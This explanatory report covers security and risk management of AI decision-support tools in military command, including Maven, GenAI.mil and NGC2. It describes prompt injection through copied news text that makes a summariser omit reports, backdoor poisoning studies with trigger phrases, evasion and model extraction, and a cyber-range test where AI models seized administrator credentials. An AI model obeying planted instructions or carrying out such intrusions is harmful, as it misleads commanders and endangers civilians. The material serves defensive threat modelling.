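# Managing the security and risks of AI in military command

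## Where AI sits in a military command chain

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to help commanders understand a battle and decide what to do next. The software merges intelligence from many sources, drafts plans, ranks targets and summarizes reports. Most of it is decision support, meaning that it informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Managing its security and risk means working out how it could fail, by accident or through enemy action, and then making those failures less likely and less harmful. Someone with the authority to do so must then accept the remaining risk.

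Most public documents on the subject are American, and their terms have changed. The Trump administration has called the Department of Defense (DoD) the Department of War since 2025, and an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the switch to SI alters no existing regulation and marks no technical milestone.

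### From sensor to order

NATO defines command and control (C2) as the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders in directing and coordinating forces and carrying out orders. In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study of Denmark's options, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) call the concept both straightforward and elusive, because it covers so much. In practice, it includes the people, procedures and systems a commander relies on to understand a situation, make decisions and direct forces.

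The path of one drone video shows how a command chain works. The drone films a truck beside a tree line, and the video travels over a radio or satellite link into a database, which stores it with a time and place. An intelligence analyst studies the footage, judges that the truck is a missile launcher and records this. The commander's staff, the officers who handle intelligence, operations and supply, then consider the launcher alongside everything else they know, including which friendly units are near, what ammunition they have and who lives in the houses behind the trees. They draw up options. The commander picks one and the staff turns it into an order, perhaps to an artillery battery or to a second drone to keep watching. Reports of the result come back and the cycle starts again.

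AI now contributes to nearly every step before the decision. In the Maven Smart System, the main US platform, image-recognition software finds and classifies objects in incoming images. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that the software draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and that another tool proposes a weapon for each target. The system also processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Staff can use it to generate courses of action, including the direction of attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the system can process damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes.

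Officially, people still choose the targets. Palantir, which builds Maven, says humans select and approve them, according to the Reuters story behind Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). But by the time a commander chooses, software may have determined which truck the analyst looked at, how it was labeled and which options the commander saw. Each stage passes on a conclusion and drops some of the evidence, so a commander can mistake an early error for a fact.

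### Three American systems and NATO's purchase

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was the first partner and left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then built a full command platform, which draws on more than 150 data sources. According to a Marine Corps message quoted in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), the government owns the platform and the data, and a contractor operates it. A language model, at first Anthropic's Claude, lets users request target lists by type and rank them by importance. After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

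Use of Maven has grown quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, counted about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. Since October every Marine Corps command can obtain accounts. The platform is also spreading beyond targeting into supply, readiness and budgeting, as Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, outlined in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. The order also moved oversight to the Pentagon's AI office, since renamed the Super Intelligence Office. In late November Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven program there, which is a problem because risk management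 depends on a known person who answers for the system.

GenAI.mil is a portal to commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the DoD added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. The models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the top DoD cloud rating for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). They are used mostly for office work: policy, logistics and administration. Of roughly 3 million personnel, 1.7 million have used the portal and about half a million use it almost daily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Mazol plans to extend such models to the secret and top-secret networks, which would bring them closer to command. The DoD had already signed agreements with eight companies in May to put AI on classified networks (ExecutiveGov, *Steve Feinberg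 Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*).

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with shared data, according to the Army's own release, DVIDS's *Army leaders*. It has four layers: transport (radio and satellite links), infrastructure (servers and cloud access), data, and applications, including AI tools. A 2025 internal Army memo criticised the security of an early version. The prototype phase ended in July 2026 with a ten-day exercise in the Californian desert that involved about 10,000 participants. Terrill reported that Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested the system, called it "functional but not optimized".

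The Army has started fielding NGC2 in pieces. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that III Armored Corps is receiving the transport and infrastructure layers, while I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, is due to get all four layers. The commander of I Corps wants the work finished by the end of fiscal 2027 but told reporters that the pace depends on resources, according to *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026), which also notes a new contract for the software company Anduril worth up to $1.8 billion. The longer-term goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army’s Battlefield Network Modernization Effort* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found no estimate of the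 total cost.

NATO has its own Maven system, which its technology agency, NCIA, bought on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters structure that runs the alliance's operations. The purchase came only six months after the agency set out the requirement. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists intelligence fusion, targeting and planning among the system's uses. According to NATO's Joint Warfare Centre (2025), the software was in place across the command by August and exercises had begun to include it. In 2026 the headquarters declared full "technical" readiness. A Bulgarian news report, *Американският изкуствен интелект, който преобразява НАТО в по-опасна военна машина*, explains that this means the system is accredited to run on the secret network, which is some way short of having every data feed connected and every user trained.

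Almost all the performance figures for these systems come from the officials who run them or the companies that sell them. These figures are counts of users, pages, targets and minutes, and none measures how often the output was right.

### The vocabulary of risk

A threat is anything that could cause harm, such as a foreign intelligence service that wants to read a division's plans. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the harm happen, such as a working account that belongs to a contractor who left last year. Likelihood is the chance that the intelligence service finds and uses that account within a given period. Impact is the damage if it does, which might be an embarrassing leak or an ambush on a route the enemy learned in advance. Risk combines likelihood and impact, so a rare but catastrophic event can rank the same as a minor one that happens often.

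A security control is a technical or procedural safeguard that lowers a risk. For example, closing accounts on the day people leave makes a break-in less likely, and storing a plan in separate files with separate permissions limits what one stolen account can expose. Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place. A serving officer authorised to open the plan could still pass it on, for instance. Because no set of controls removes all risk, in the United States a senior person, the authorising official, has to accept the residual risk before a system goes into use.

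Security specialists also ask which property of the information an incident would damage. One such property is confidentiality, which means that only authorised people can learn the information. AI complicates this, as Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom illustrated with a hypothetical case in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment status and deployment plans, all properly protected. When somebody asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system produces a list of weak points that no single document contained. That list would be more valuable to an enemy than any of the inputs.

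Integrity means that nobody has altered the information without authority. If an intruder moves a friendly company's stored position by two kilometres, or deletes the no-strike outline around a hospital, the map still looks normal. Availability means that the system works when people need it. It can become unavailable because an enemy jams the satellite link during an attack, or because a server overheats. Some NGC2 hardware struggled in the desert heat in July.

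### Harm with and without an attacker

An attacker may steal data, corrupt it, feed a model misleading material or knock out the network. Plenty of harm can also occur without an attacker. Data can become outdated. A preliminary US military assessment traced the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to intelligence maps that still omitted the building's conversion to civilian use. Models can drift, losing accuracy as the conditions of use move away from those of training. For example, software that learned to spot vehicles in desert footage may do worse over snow and forest. People can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House fears that this could reduce the approval of targets to a formality.

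Deliberate tampering and ordinary error need different remedies. A digital signature can prove that nobody has changed a map since its maker signed it, but not that the barracks on the map is still a barracks. Updating maps carefully does little to stop an intruder from editing them afterwards. Yet the two problems may look identical to the commander, and they can compound each other. For example, an attacker who plants one false report gains a great deal if the staff have stopped checking. Trabucco and Larsen warn of poisoned data, automation bias and human overseers overwhelmed by the volume of information.

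### Why a headquarters differs from an office

The same language model can fill in a travel form and draft a situation report, but the risk depends on the setting. The first factor is secrecy. At the conference Harper covered, Mazol said that the DoD cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data, and that secure computing is scarce and expensive. Secrecy also means that fewer outsiders can examine a system and find its faults.

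The enemy also studies the system and adapts. A hostile intelligence service has already chosen its target and can spend years on it, whereas criminals who attack businesses will often move on to an easier victim.

Communications are unreliable, partly because the enemy disrupts them. The Army designs NGC2 for links that are weak, intermittent or cut off. As Lawrence noted, the war in Ukraine has shown that even a small radio signal can bring a drone attack within minutes. A headquarters may have to stop transmitting to survive, and work from the data it last received. Any safeguard that depends on a constant connection to a central server will fail when that happens.

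Reviewers also have little time. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, an average of over 340 a day. This figure indicates the volume that reviewers faced, but not how long anyone spent on a single target, because many teams worked in parallel.

Last, errors can kill people and cannot be undone. Delay can also kill, for example if a check holds up the warning of a missile attack. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argued in July that the biggest risk to national defence is failing to move fast enough. His argument has some merit, but it does not show that any particular safeguard causes a deadly delay. Somebody has to measure the delay and compare it with the harm the safeguard prevents.

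### A worked example: the headquarters assistant

In a hypothetical example, an AI assistant runs on a secret network at a division headquarters. Overnight it takes in three kinds of material. Subordinate units file reports on their positions, losses, fuel and contacts with the enemy. A transfer system copies open-source text, such as news and social media posts, from the internet onto the classified network. Other software supplies short summaries of what drones and radars have detected. Before dawn, a language model turns all this into a two-page situation summary with a few suggested priorities, such as watching a particular bridge or resupplying a particular battalion first. An intelligence officer edits the draft, and the commander reads it at the morning briefing. The assistant has no link to any weapon and cannot send orders.

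The example is invented, but its parts exist. The Marines have replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. A Pentagon team built an agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps, to write spot reports for the World Cup task force. The team's leader said at the event MeriTalk covered that the agent cut the job from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

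Much of the danger in using AI to draft a commander's intelligence summary comes from treating the task as clerical work. The model draws on open-source text, which anyone can write, including the enemy. It also draws on unit reports that may be honest but six hours old, and on sensor summaries that repeat the mistakes of the software that made them. Outside companies may maintain much of the infrastructure layer, which is the hardware, cloud services and software that host the model and control access to it. The commander sees only the two-page summary. If the draft leaves out a line about refugees on the road to the bridge and the intelligence officer does not notice, the commander cannot tell from those pages that it is missing.

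## Listing the threats to a command system

The line about refugees could be missing from the commander's two pages for several reasons. The language model may have treated it as minor, or the unit that saw the refugees may have reported late. Somebody may have planted text in a news article that led the model to drop the line, or an intruder may have deleted the report overnight. Security staff set out such possibilities in a threat model, a structured account of what needs protection, who might attack it, what access they have and what they could cause. They write it before choosing safeguards because keeping intruders out of the system doesn't stop the model from being misled by text planted in a news article.

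### Building a threat model

Listing the threats starts with identifying the assets to protect. For the headquarters assistant, these include the unit reports and the plans they reveal, the accuracy of the summary, and its arrival before the morning briefing. If staff can query the assistant, the log of their questions is also an asset, though people tend to overlook it. When an officer asks five times in one night about the depth of a river, anyone who reads the log can infer where the division may cross.

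The next threats to list are attackers, and it helps to sort them by the access they have. Anyone can publish a post that the transfer system might copy onto the secret network. An enemy unit in the field can park a decoy where a drone will film it, or jam a radio link. A supplier's technician may hold a maintenance account on the servers, and every officer in the headquarters has a login. A foreign intelligence service could gain any of these kinds of access through bribery, theft or long-term infiltration.

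To find the routes of attack, the analyst diagrams how data moves through the system and marks each point where material from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part. The assistant has at least five such points: the unit reports, the open-source feed, the sensor summaries, the supplier's software updates and the user accounts.

Finally, the analyst traces each route of attack to the decision it could affect. Without this step, the threat model is a list of technical faults that nobody at headquarters can rank by seriousness. For example, a planted instruction that makes the draft end with a rude word is embarrassing, but the same technique could remove every mention of the eastern road, and the commander might then send a supply convoy down it.

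### Catalogues of known attacks

Analysts can take routes of attack from an existing review. *A Review on C3I Systems' Security* (Ahmad, Dharmadasa and colleagues, 2021) lists 13 vulnerabilities, 19 kinds of attack and 40 countermeasures, drawn from research published since 2000 on command, control, communication and intelligence systems. Ten of the attacks apply only to communications, including jamming, eavesdropping and various ways of diverting radio traffic through an enemy's node. AI appears as a target in only two places: poisoned training data, which the review classes as tampering, and malware altered to get past an AI-based detector. The review does not list prompt injection, because headquarters were not yet using language models.

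Their review is still useful for its older material. When they matched attacks to vulnerabilities, they found that commercial off-the-shelf components were exposed to all 19 attacks. This is partly because the category is so broad that it can include any flaw, but the finding matters more now that so much military AI is commercial software. They also recount a 2010 breach in which intruders reached 75 databases through the US Army's website using a common technique called SQL injection, in which a web page passes an attacker's text to the database as a command.

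The usual reference for attacks on AI itself is ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains it. ATLAS describes attacks by tactic and technique. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting initial access to a system, and a technique is a way to achieve that goal, such as compromising a supplier of the AI model. The entries come from real-world attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, who play the attacker with permission. An entry therefore shows that an attack is possible, perhaps only in a laboratory, but not how likely it is against a particular headquarters.

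The DoD (2025) relied heavily on ATLAS for its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, whose second version dates from July 2025. It sorts threats by phase of the system's life:

| Phase | Threats listed | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Design and purchase | 1 | Compromise of the supply chain for hardware, data, software or the model |
| Development | 4 | Poisoning, unauthorised access, wrong configuration, theft of training data to build a substitute model |
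| Deployment and use | 23 | Evasion, extraction, injection, denial of service, misconfiguration and others |
| Monitoring | 3 | Evasion, flooding with false data, running up costs |

The 23 entries are different kinds of thing, so their number is less informative than it looks. "Intellectual property theft" is an attacker's aim, "misconfiguration" is a weakness, and "continue training after deployment" is a choice the system's owner makes. "Discover model family", "train proxy model" and "verify attack" could all be steps in one operation, in which the attacker works out what sort of model is in use, builds a stand-in and rehearses the attack on it. The three monitoring threats repeat entries from the list of 23.

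DoD officials describe the tables as a starting point. A team that checked all 23 rows would still miss drift, which the guide discusses in its text but not in the table. The rows also cover only the computer system, so the team would have to work out the effect on the commander.

A threat model needs to include harm that nobody intends, such as harm from drift. *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications*, a survey by Yorkman and Reith presented at the 2025 European Conference on Cyber Warfare and Security (ECCWS), allows for such harm by dividing the risks of language models into weaknesses in the system and outside threats. The weaknesses are leaked data, bias, output that breaks the organisation's rules, and misinformation, including confident statements that the model has made up. The outside threats are chiefly manipulated prompts and poisoned data.

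The division is useful, but its categories overlap. A model that memorises its training text has a weakness, and that weakness is also a route of attack once a spy finds questions that make the model reproduce the text. Yorkman and Reith, of the Air Force Institute of Technology, review other people's research and report no measurements of their own. Their division is most useful as a prompt to ask whether each harmful outcome on the list could also happen with no enemy involved.

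### Poisoning the training data

Training adjusts a model to fit examples, so an attacker who can plant examples can train it to do something its owner never intended. DoD guidance distinguishes between adding false examples to a data set, altering the examples or labels already in it, and tampering with the learning process itself. Crude poisoning makes a model worse in general, and testers have a fair chance of noticing. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker trained it to do.

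Earlier research on poisoning in the first, largest stage of training assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous amount of text, so the attack seemed less practical as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

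The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random gibberish. A model with the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor in models of every size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or fewer than two word fragments in every million. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect.

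Souly and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the gibberish. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. The fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present.

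A classified network gives limited protection against a backdoor in a model. Commercial developers train the large models that the DoD buys, mostly on public text, before those models reach a secret network. If a model arrives with a backdoor, disconnecting the network from the internet does not remove it. An attacker still has to get the backdoor's trigger onto the network, but could do so through the social media posts that the headquarters assistant copies in every night.

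Even so, the experiment is far from showing that an enemy could secretly distort a commander's summary. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are generally thought to be far bigger. The researchers put their documents directly into the training data, whereas an attacker would have to get them past whatever filtering the developer applies. The backdoors made the model produce gibberish or German, which any staff officer would notice. A backdoor that made the model leave out one kind of unit would be far more useful to an enemy, but the researchers did not try to build one.

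Fine-tuning may be the more pressing worry for armed forces, because a military data set is likely to be small and a few contractors may label it. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often gather fine-tuning data and that an adversary could infiltrate them. However, researchers have studied how practical this is much less than they have studied tampering with public web pages.

### Deceiving the model in use

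An evasion attack changes a model's input without altering the model. An image classifier scores a picture against labels such as "truck", "bus" and "launcher", and outputs the label with the highest score. The boundary it has learned between trucks and launchers differs from the one a person would draw, so a change that seems insignificant to a person can make it label a truck as a launcher, or the reverse.

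Armies have long used nets and dummy tanks to deceive observers. The new problem is scale, because a pattern that fools the classifier on one drone may fool every drone that runs the same software.

Evasion requires no access to the classified network, because the false signal comes in through the sensor. The headquarters assistant is especially exposed because it receives only a line of text, such as "two civilian lorries", and has no picture to check. The enemy has difficulty getting feedback, since a unit that paints its vehicles rarely learns whether it fooled the drone overhead. This makes a stand-in model to test against very useful.

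Prompt injection exploits the lack of a fully reliable way for a language model to distinguish instructions from the other text it processes. When staff instruct a model to summarise the night's reports, it receives both their instruction and the words of a copied news article as text. If the article contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, the model may follow it, for example by omitting a topic, giving one source too much weight or adding a false priority.

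Yorkman and Reith discuss a related problem, in which attackers write prompts to push a model into harmful output. They report that keyword filters work poorly because an attacker can choose other words. The DoD's table for deployed systems has only a general entry for "injection attacks", which also covers older attacks on databases, so a team working from that table would have to add prompt injection explicitly.

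The headquarters assistant is most exposed to instructions planted in the text it reads. Filters at the border of a secret network typically look for malicious code coming in and secrets going out, so an instruction in plain English can pass through. The enemy only needs to publish something that the transfer system will collect. Because the assistant cannot send orders or operate other software, the worst a planted instruction can do is spoil the draft. A program with permission to move files or assign tasks to drones could do much more damage after reading the same text.

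Flooding is an attack by volume, which the DoD calls spamming with chaff data, after the metal strips that aircraft scatter to clutter enemy radar. If 400 new accounts all report tanks at the same bridge, no single report is convincing, but a model that treats repetition as confirmation will move the bridge to the top of the summary. Flooding can also hide one true report among thousands of irrelevant ones.

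Attackers can also target the people and software that monitor the assistant. Hostile queries can make monitoring so expensive, or set off so many alarms, that the safeguard becomes a burden. In "cost harvesting", a closely related threat among the 23 entries, the attacker sends requests that consume a lot of computing. This produces a large bill in a commercial cloud, while in a field headquarters with one rack of servers it delays the assistant's summary.

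### Drawing secrets out of the model

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model, either by stealing its files or by sending it many inputs, recording its answers and training a second model to imitate them. The copy has some value in itself, but in war the enemy would mainly use it to rehearse attacks, testing disguises or planted sentences on it without alerting anyone.

Isolation helps a good deal here because an outsider cannot send thousands of questions to a model on a secret network. But much of this protection disappears if the military bought a commercial model that the enemy can also use. An intelligence service with an ordinary subscription could test its wording on a model closely related to the headquarters assistant. The test would be imperfect because the service would not know the assistant's exact instructions or settings.

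Other attacks recover information about a model's training data. Models tend to respond more confidently to examples they were trained on, so an attacker can sometimes infer that a particular item was in the training set. If that item is a photograph of the enemy's new radar, the enemy learns that someone got close enough to take it. Model inversion reconstructs features of the training data from the model's outputs. Language models can also memorise passages and repeat them word for word.

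Yorkman and Reith expect any model trained on classified data to be classified as well, but they still see a danger if access controls fail or if someone later uses the model outside its original setting. They found no design method that provably prevents memorisation and leakage. A model trained only on public text, however, has few military secrets to leak. The headquarters assistant is more likely to leak the reports it reads each night to a user who is not authorised to see all of them.

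### Breaking into the network underneath

Without using any of these techniques, an intruder with the server's administrator password can read every report, rewrite the summary after the model has drafted it, replace the model or turn it off. The DoD list of 23 includes several ordinary security failures like this, such as broken access control and physical access to the equipment.

AI has made such break-ins easier, as a test called Zero Energy showed in December 2026. For the test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had separate zones for corporate, management and research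 systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. It had no deliberately planted way in, unlike the test network that a model first beat in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Each AI model started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials, and was told only to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research zone. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

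The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* mentions a breach that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Human experts had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

The conditions of the test favoured the attacker in several ways:

- **No defenders.** Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for an intruder or responding to one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who said the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.
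- **Extra starting access.** A router error let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI described this as starting from "assumed compromise".
- **Safeguards off.** AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. In its own tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests.
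- **Weakened software.** The machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that shields login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation. That may have mattered in a test whose goal was a login secret.

Twelve successes out of twelve on one network are also weak evidence about other networks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, covers testing that was partly done on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". So a model that succeeds every time in one simulation can still fail most of the time against difficult real targets.

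The test did not measure how an attacker would get into a classified network from outside. Such a network has no open connection to the internet, so the attacker needs another way in, perhaps an insider or a tampered update from a supplier. Once inside, the attacker also has to keep an AI model running. The most capable models run in large data centres, so an agent inside an isolated network would need a hidden link to the outside or enough local computing power to run a model. AISI plans a new version of the test with separate starting positions outside and inside the network.

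In other respects, the simulation may have been harder to attack than a real headquarters. It had no users to trick and no ageing equipment, and Haigh suggested that many live company networks are less secure. Zero Energy also ran entirely on its owner's premises. AISI considers this unusual for a company today, but it is closer to how an isolated military network runs.

A headquarters also cannot rely on the safeguards in commercial models, because an attacking state may use its own models or open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading ones in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed, although it did not assume they would match the most recent jumps. According to Fakti.bg, AISI forecasts that open-weight models may reach comparable ability in 2027.

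NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. A foreign intelligence service can easily afford $168, but skilled people are scarce, and a service that needs fewer of them for each break-in can attack more headquarters at once. Before December 2026, it would have been pessimistic to assume that an intruder with a foothold and no password could take over an unwatched network in less than a day, but a prudent planner would now include that assumption in a threat model.

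### Threats to the headquarters assistant

The table below applies these threats to the hypothetical assistant. Its order is not a ranking.

| Threat | What the attacker needs | What goes wrong | Possible effect on the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A way to get documents into the model's training data | A trigger in a copied post garbles or distorts the draft | Starts the briefing with no usable summary, or a skewed one |
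| Evasion | A disguised vehicle in view of a drone | Sensor software reports a launcher as a lorry, and the assistant repeats it | Moves a unit into the launcher's range |
| Prompt injection | A published text that the transfer system copies | The model obeys a planted instruction and omits reports about one road | Sends a convoy down a road full of refugees |
| Flooding with false data | Many online accounts | Repeated claims about one bridge rise to the top of the summary | Watches the wrong bridge |
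| Model extraction | A login, stolen files or access to the same commercial model | The enemy rehearses on a copy | None directly, but other attacks become more reliable |
| Inference about training data, or leaked reports | A login or a stolen account | Answers reveal material the user should not see | Carries out a plan the enemy already knows |
| Network compromise | A foothold, such as a supplier's maintenance account | An intruder reads the reports or edits the finished summary | Decides on a picture the enemy has drawn |
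| Error without an attacker | Nothing | The model relies on a report six hours old or invents a detail | Resupplies the wrong battalion first |

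## Ranking the risks

The staff who run the headquarters assistant cannot work on all eight threats in that table at once. They may have one security engineer and three weeks before an exercise, so somebody has to decide whether the engineer starts with the supplier's maintenance account, the open-source feed or the stale unit reports. The authorising official, who later has to accept the residual risk, will want to know the reason for that choice.

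### Likelihood and impact

The simplest method is to score each threat from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two. Suppose the staff think the enemy will probably publish text with a planted instruction (likelihood 4) and that losing every report about one road would be serious (impact 4). Prompt injection then scores 16. A poisoned model could do as much damage (4) but would be harder for the enemy to arrange (2), so it scores 8 and the staff would deal with it later. Many organisations plot the results on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other.

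Multiplying likelihood by impact is less precise than it looks. On a five-point scale, 4 means more than 2 but not necessarily twice as much. Multiplying also gives a rude word in the summary every week (likelihood 5, impact 1) the same score as an ambush on a convoy whose route leaked (likelihood 1, impact 5), and no commander would rank them equally.

Likelihood is the harder score to justify, partly because nobody publishes a count of attacks on AI in headquarters. *Cybersecurity for tactical 6G networks* (Suomalainen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) found no public statistics even for attacks on the networks of police and rescue services. The likelihood of each attack also depends partly on what the staff have already done to prevent the others. If they screen the open-source feed well, the enemy may target the supplier's technician instead. The scores also go out of date, as the Zero Energy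 test showed for network break-ins.

*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) applies the method in a military setting. The five students at the US Naval Postgraduate School who wrote it studied battle management aids, programs that help an operator decide, for example, whether an incoming object is hostile. They split an air-defence engagement into four steps (sensing, communicating, engaging and checking whether the target is destroyed) and listed what could go wrong at each. They worked through three scenarios, placed the failures in risk matrices and sorted them into low, moderate and high risk, using a framework from the US standards agency NIST.

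In ballistic missile defence, the trouble comes from operators who do not trust the software. For a ship defending itself, it comes from faulty training data, and in the defence of a wider area, it comes from bias towards the strategic or the theatre level of command. All three problems can arise without an attacker. In the ship scenario, the students traced two opposite outcomes to the training data: a hostile attack gets through, or the ship attacks somebody who is not hostile. Faulty training data is hard to score because it has no single impact, so it needs a separate score for each outcome.

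The students drew the scenarios from their experience. Two worked for the Missile Defense Agency and one was a serving Marine officer. Their expertise is relevant, but this is still the judgement of a small student team, made before language models reached command staffs. Their procedure transfers to the headquarters assistant much better than their scores do. A missile crew has minutes or less, and distrust that delays a launch could be fatal. The intelligence officer who edits the morning summary has more time, and some distrust would probably improve the result.

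### Three papers on security

Planners have no count of attacks to go on, and published research offers little help in estimating likelihoods and impacts. *The Development of Artificial Intelligence in Defense Command and Control (C2) Systems* (Wijaya and Riduan, 2026) reviews 25 papers published from 2021 to 2023, selected from Scopus, a large database of academic journals. Only three were about security and risk, compared with six about decision support and six about explaining AI and earning users' trust.

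One of the three proposes an AI-based defence for command networks, another covers how to manage cyberattacks on AI systems, and the third looks at cognitive bias in decisions made with AI. Wijaya and Riduan draw two dimensions of security from this literature: protecting the AI from attacks such as data poisoning, and using AI to detect attacks on other systems. The two overlap in practice, because a program that watches the assistant's network for intruders is itself a model that an intruder can try to evade. Cognitive bias fits neither dimension, although a biased officer can harm a decision as much as a poisoned model can.

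The three papers are hard to trace. The review's reference list identifies only two of them, omitting the one on cyberattacks against AI systems. The network-defence paper, credited to Al-Hawawreh and Denko, is supposed to be article 103321 in a 2022 volume of a security journal. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists that volume's contents in *Journal of Information Security and Applications, Volume 70* (2022), but no article there has that number or title. The paper is also missing from dblp's *Muna Al-Hawawreh*, which lists the first author's publications up to early 2026. The newest entry in dblp's *Mieso K. Denko* is from 2013, nine years before the supposed date.

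The paper on cognitive bias has a smaller problem. Wijaya and Riduan cite pages 1 to 16 of the journal's third issue of 2022. The research index SafetyLit lists another article from that issue on pages 157 to 176, and its other entries suggest that the journal numbers its pages continuously through the year, so the cited page numbers are probably wrong. The paper may or may not be real. The network-defence citation fails every possible check against dblp, although bibliographies do have gaps. The paper's reported success at spotting intrusions in real time should not count as evidence until somebody produces the paper.

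In their review, Wijaya and Riduan score six technologies from 1 to 4 on ten criteria, such as speed, data security and robustness. They mistakenly rank graph neural networks, which model the links between units, sensors and threats, first with an average of about 3.0. The scores in their table average 2.8 for graph neural networks and 3.0 for teams of people and machines, a technology they describe as immature.

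Even with perfect references, 25 papers from one database would be a small sample. Wijaya and Riduan left out anything not in English, as well as internal technical reports, where armed forces would record many of their security problems. The period they covered ends before the military adopted the language models it now uses. A count of papers measures what academics chose to publish, so three papers out of 25 does not mean that security makes up 12% of the danger.

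### Asking experts to compare

Without data, analysts rely on expert judgement. They can collect it more carefully by asking experts to compare risks than by asking them to score each one out of five. People often find it easier to say that one risk matters twice as much as another than to give either an absolute score.

The NATO Command and Control Centre of Excellence took this approach to AI in command and control in a 2025 study with the Turkish National Defence University and the Turkish Air Force Academy. Its authors, three Turkish officers (Mehmet Bozkurt, Serhat Saylam and Rabia Saylam) and the academic Fatma Kutlu Gündoğdu, ranked "security and threats" as the biggest concern and problems with the AI's outputs as less critical.

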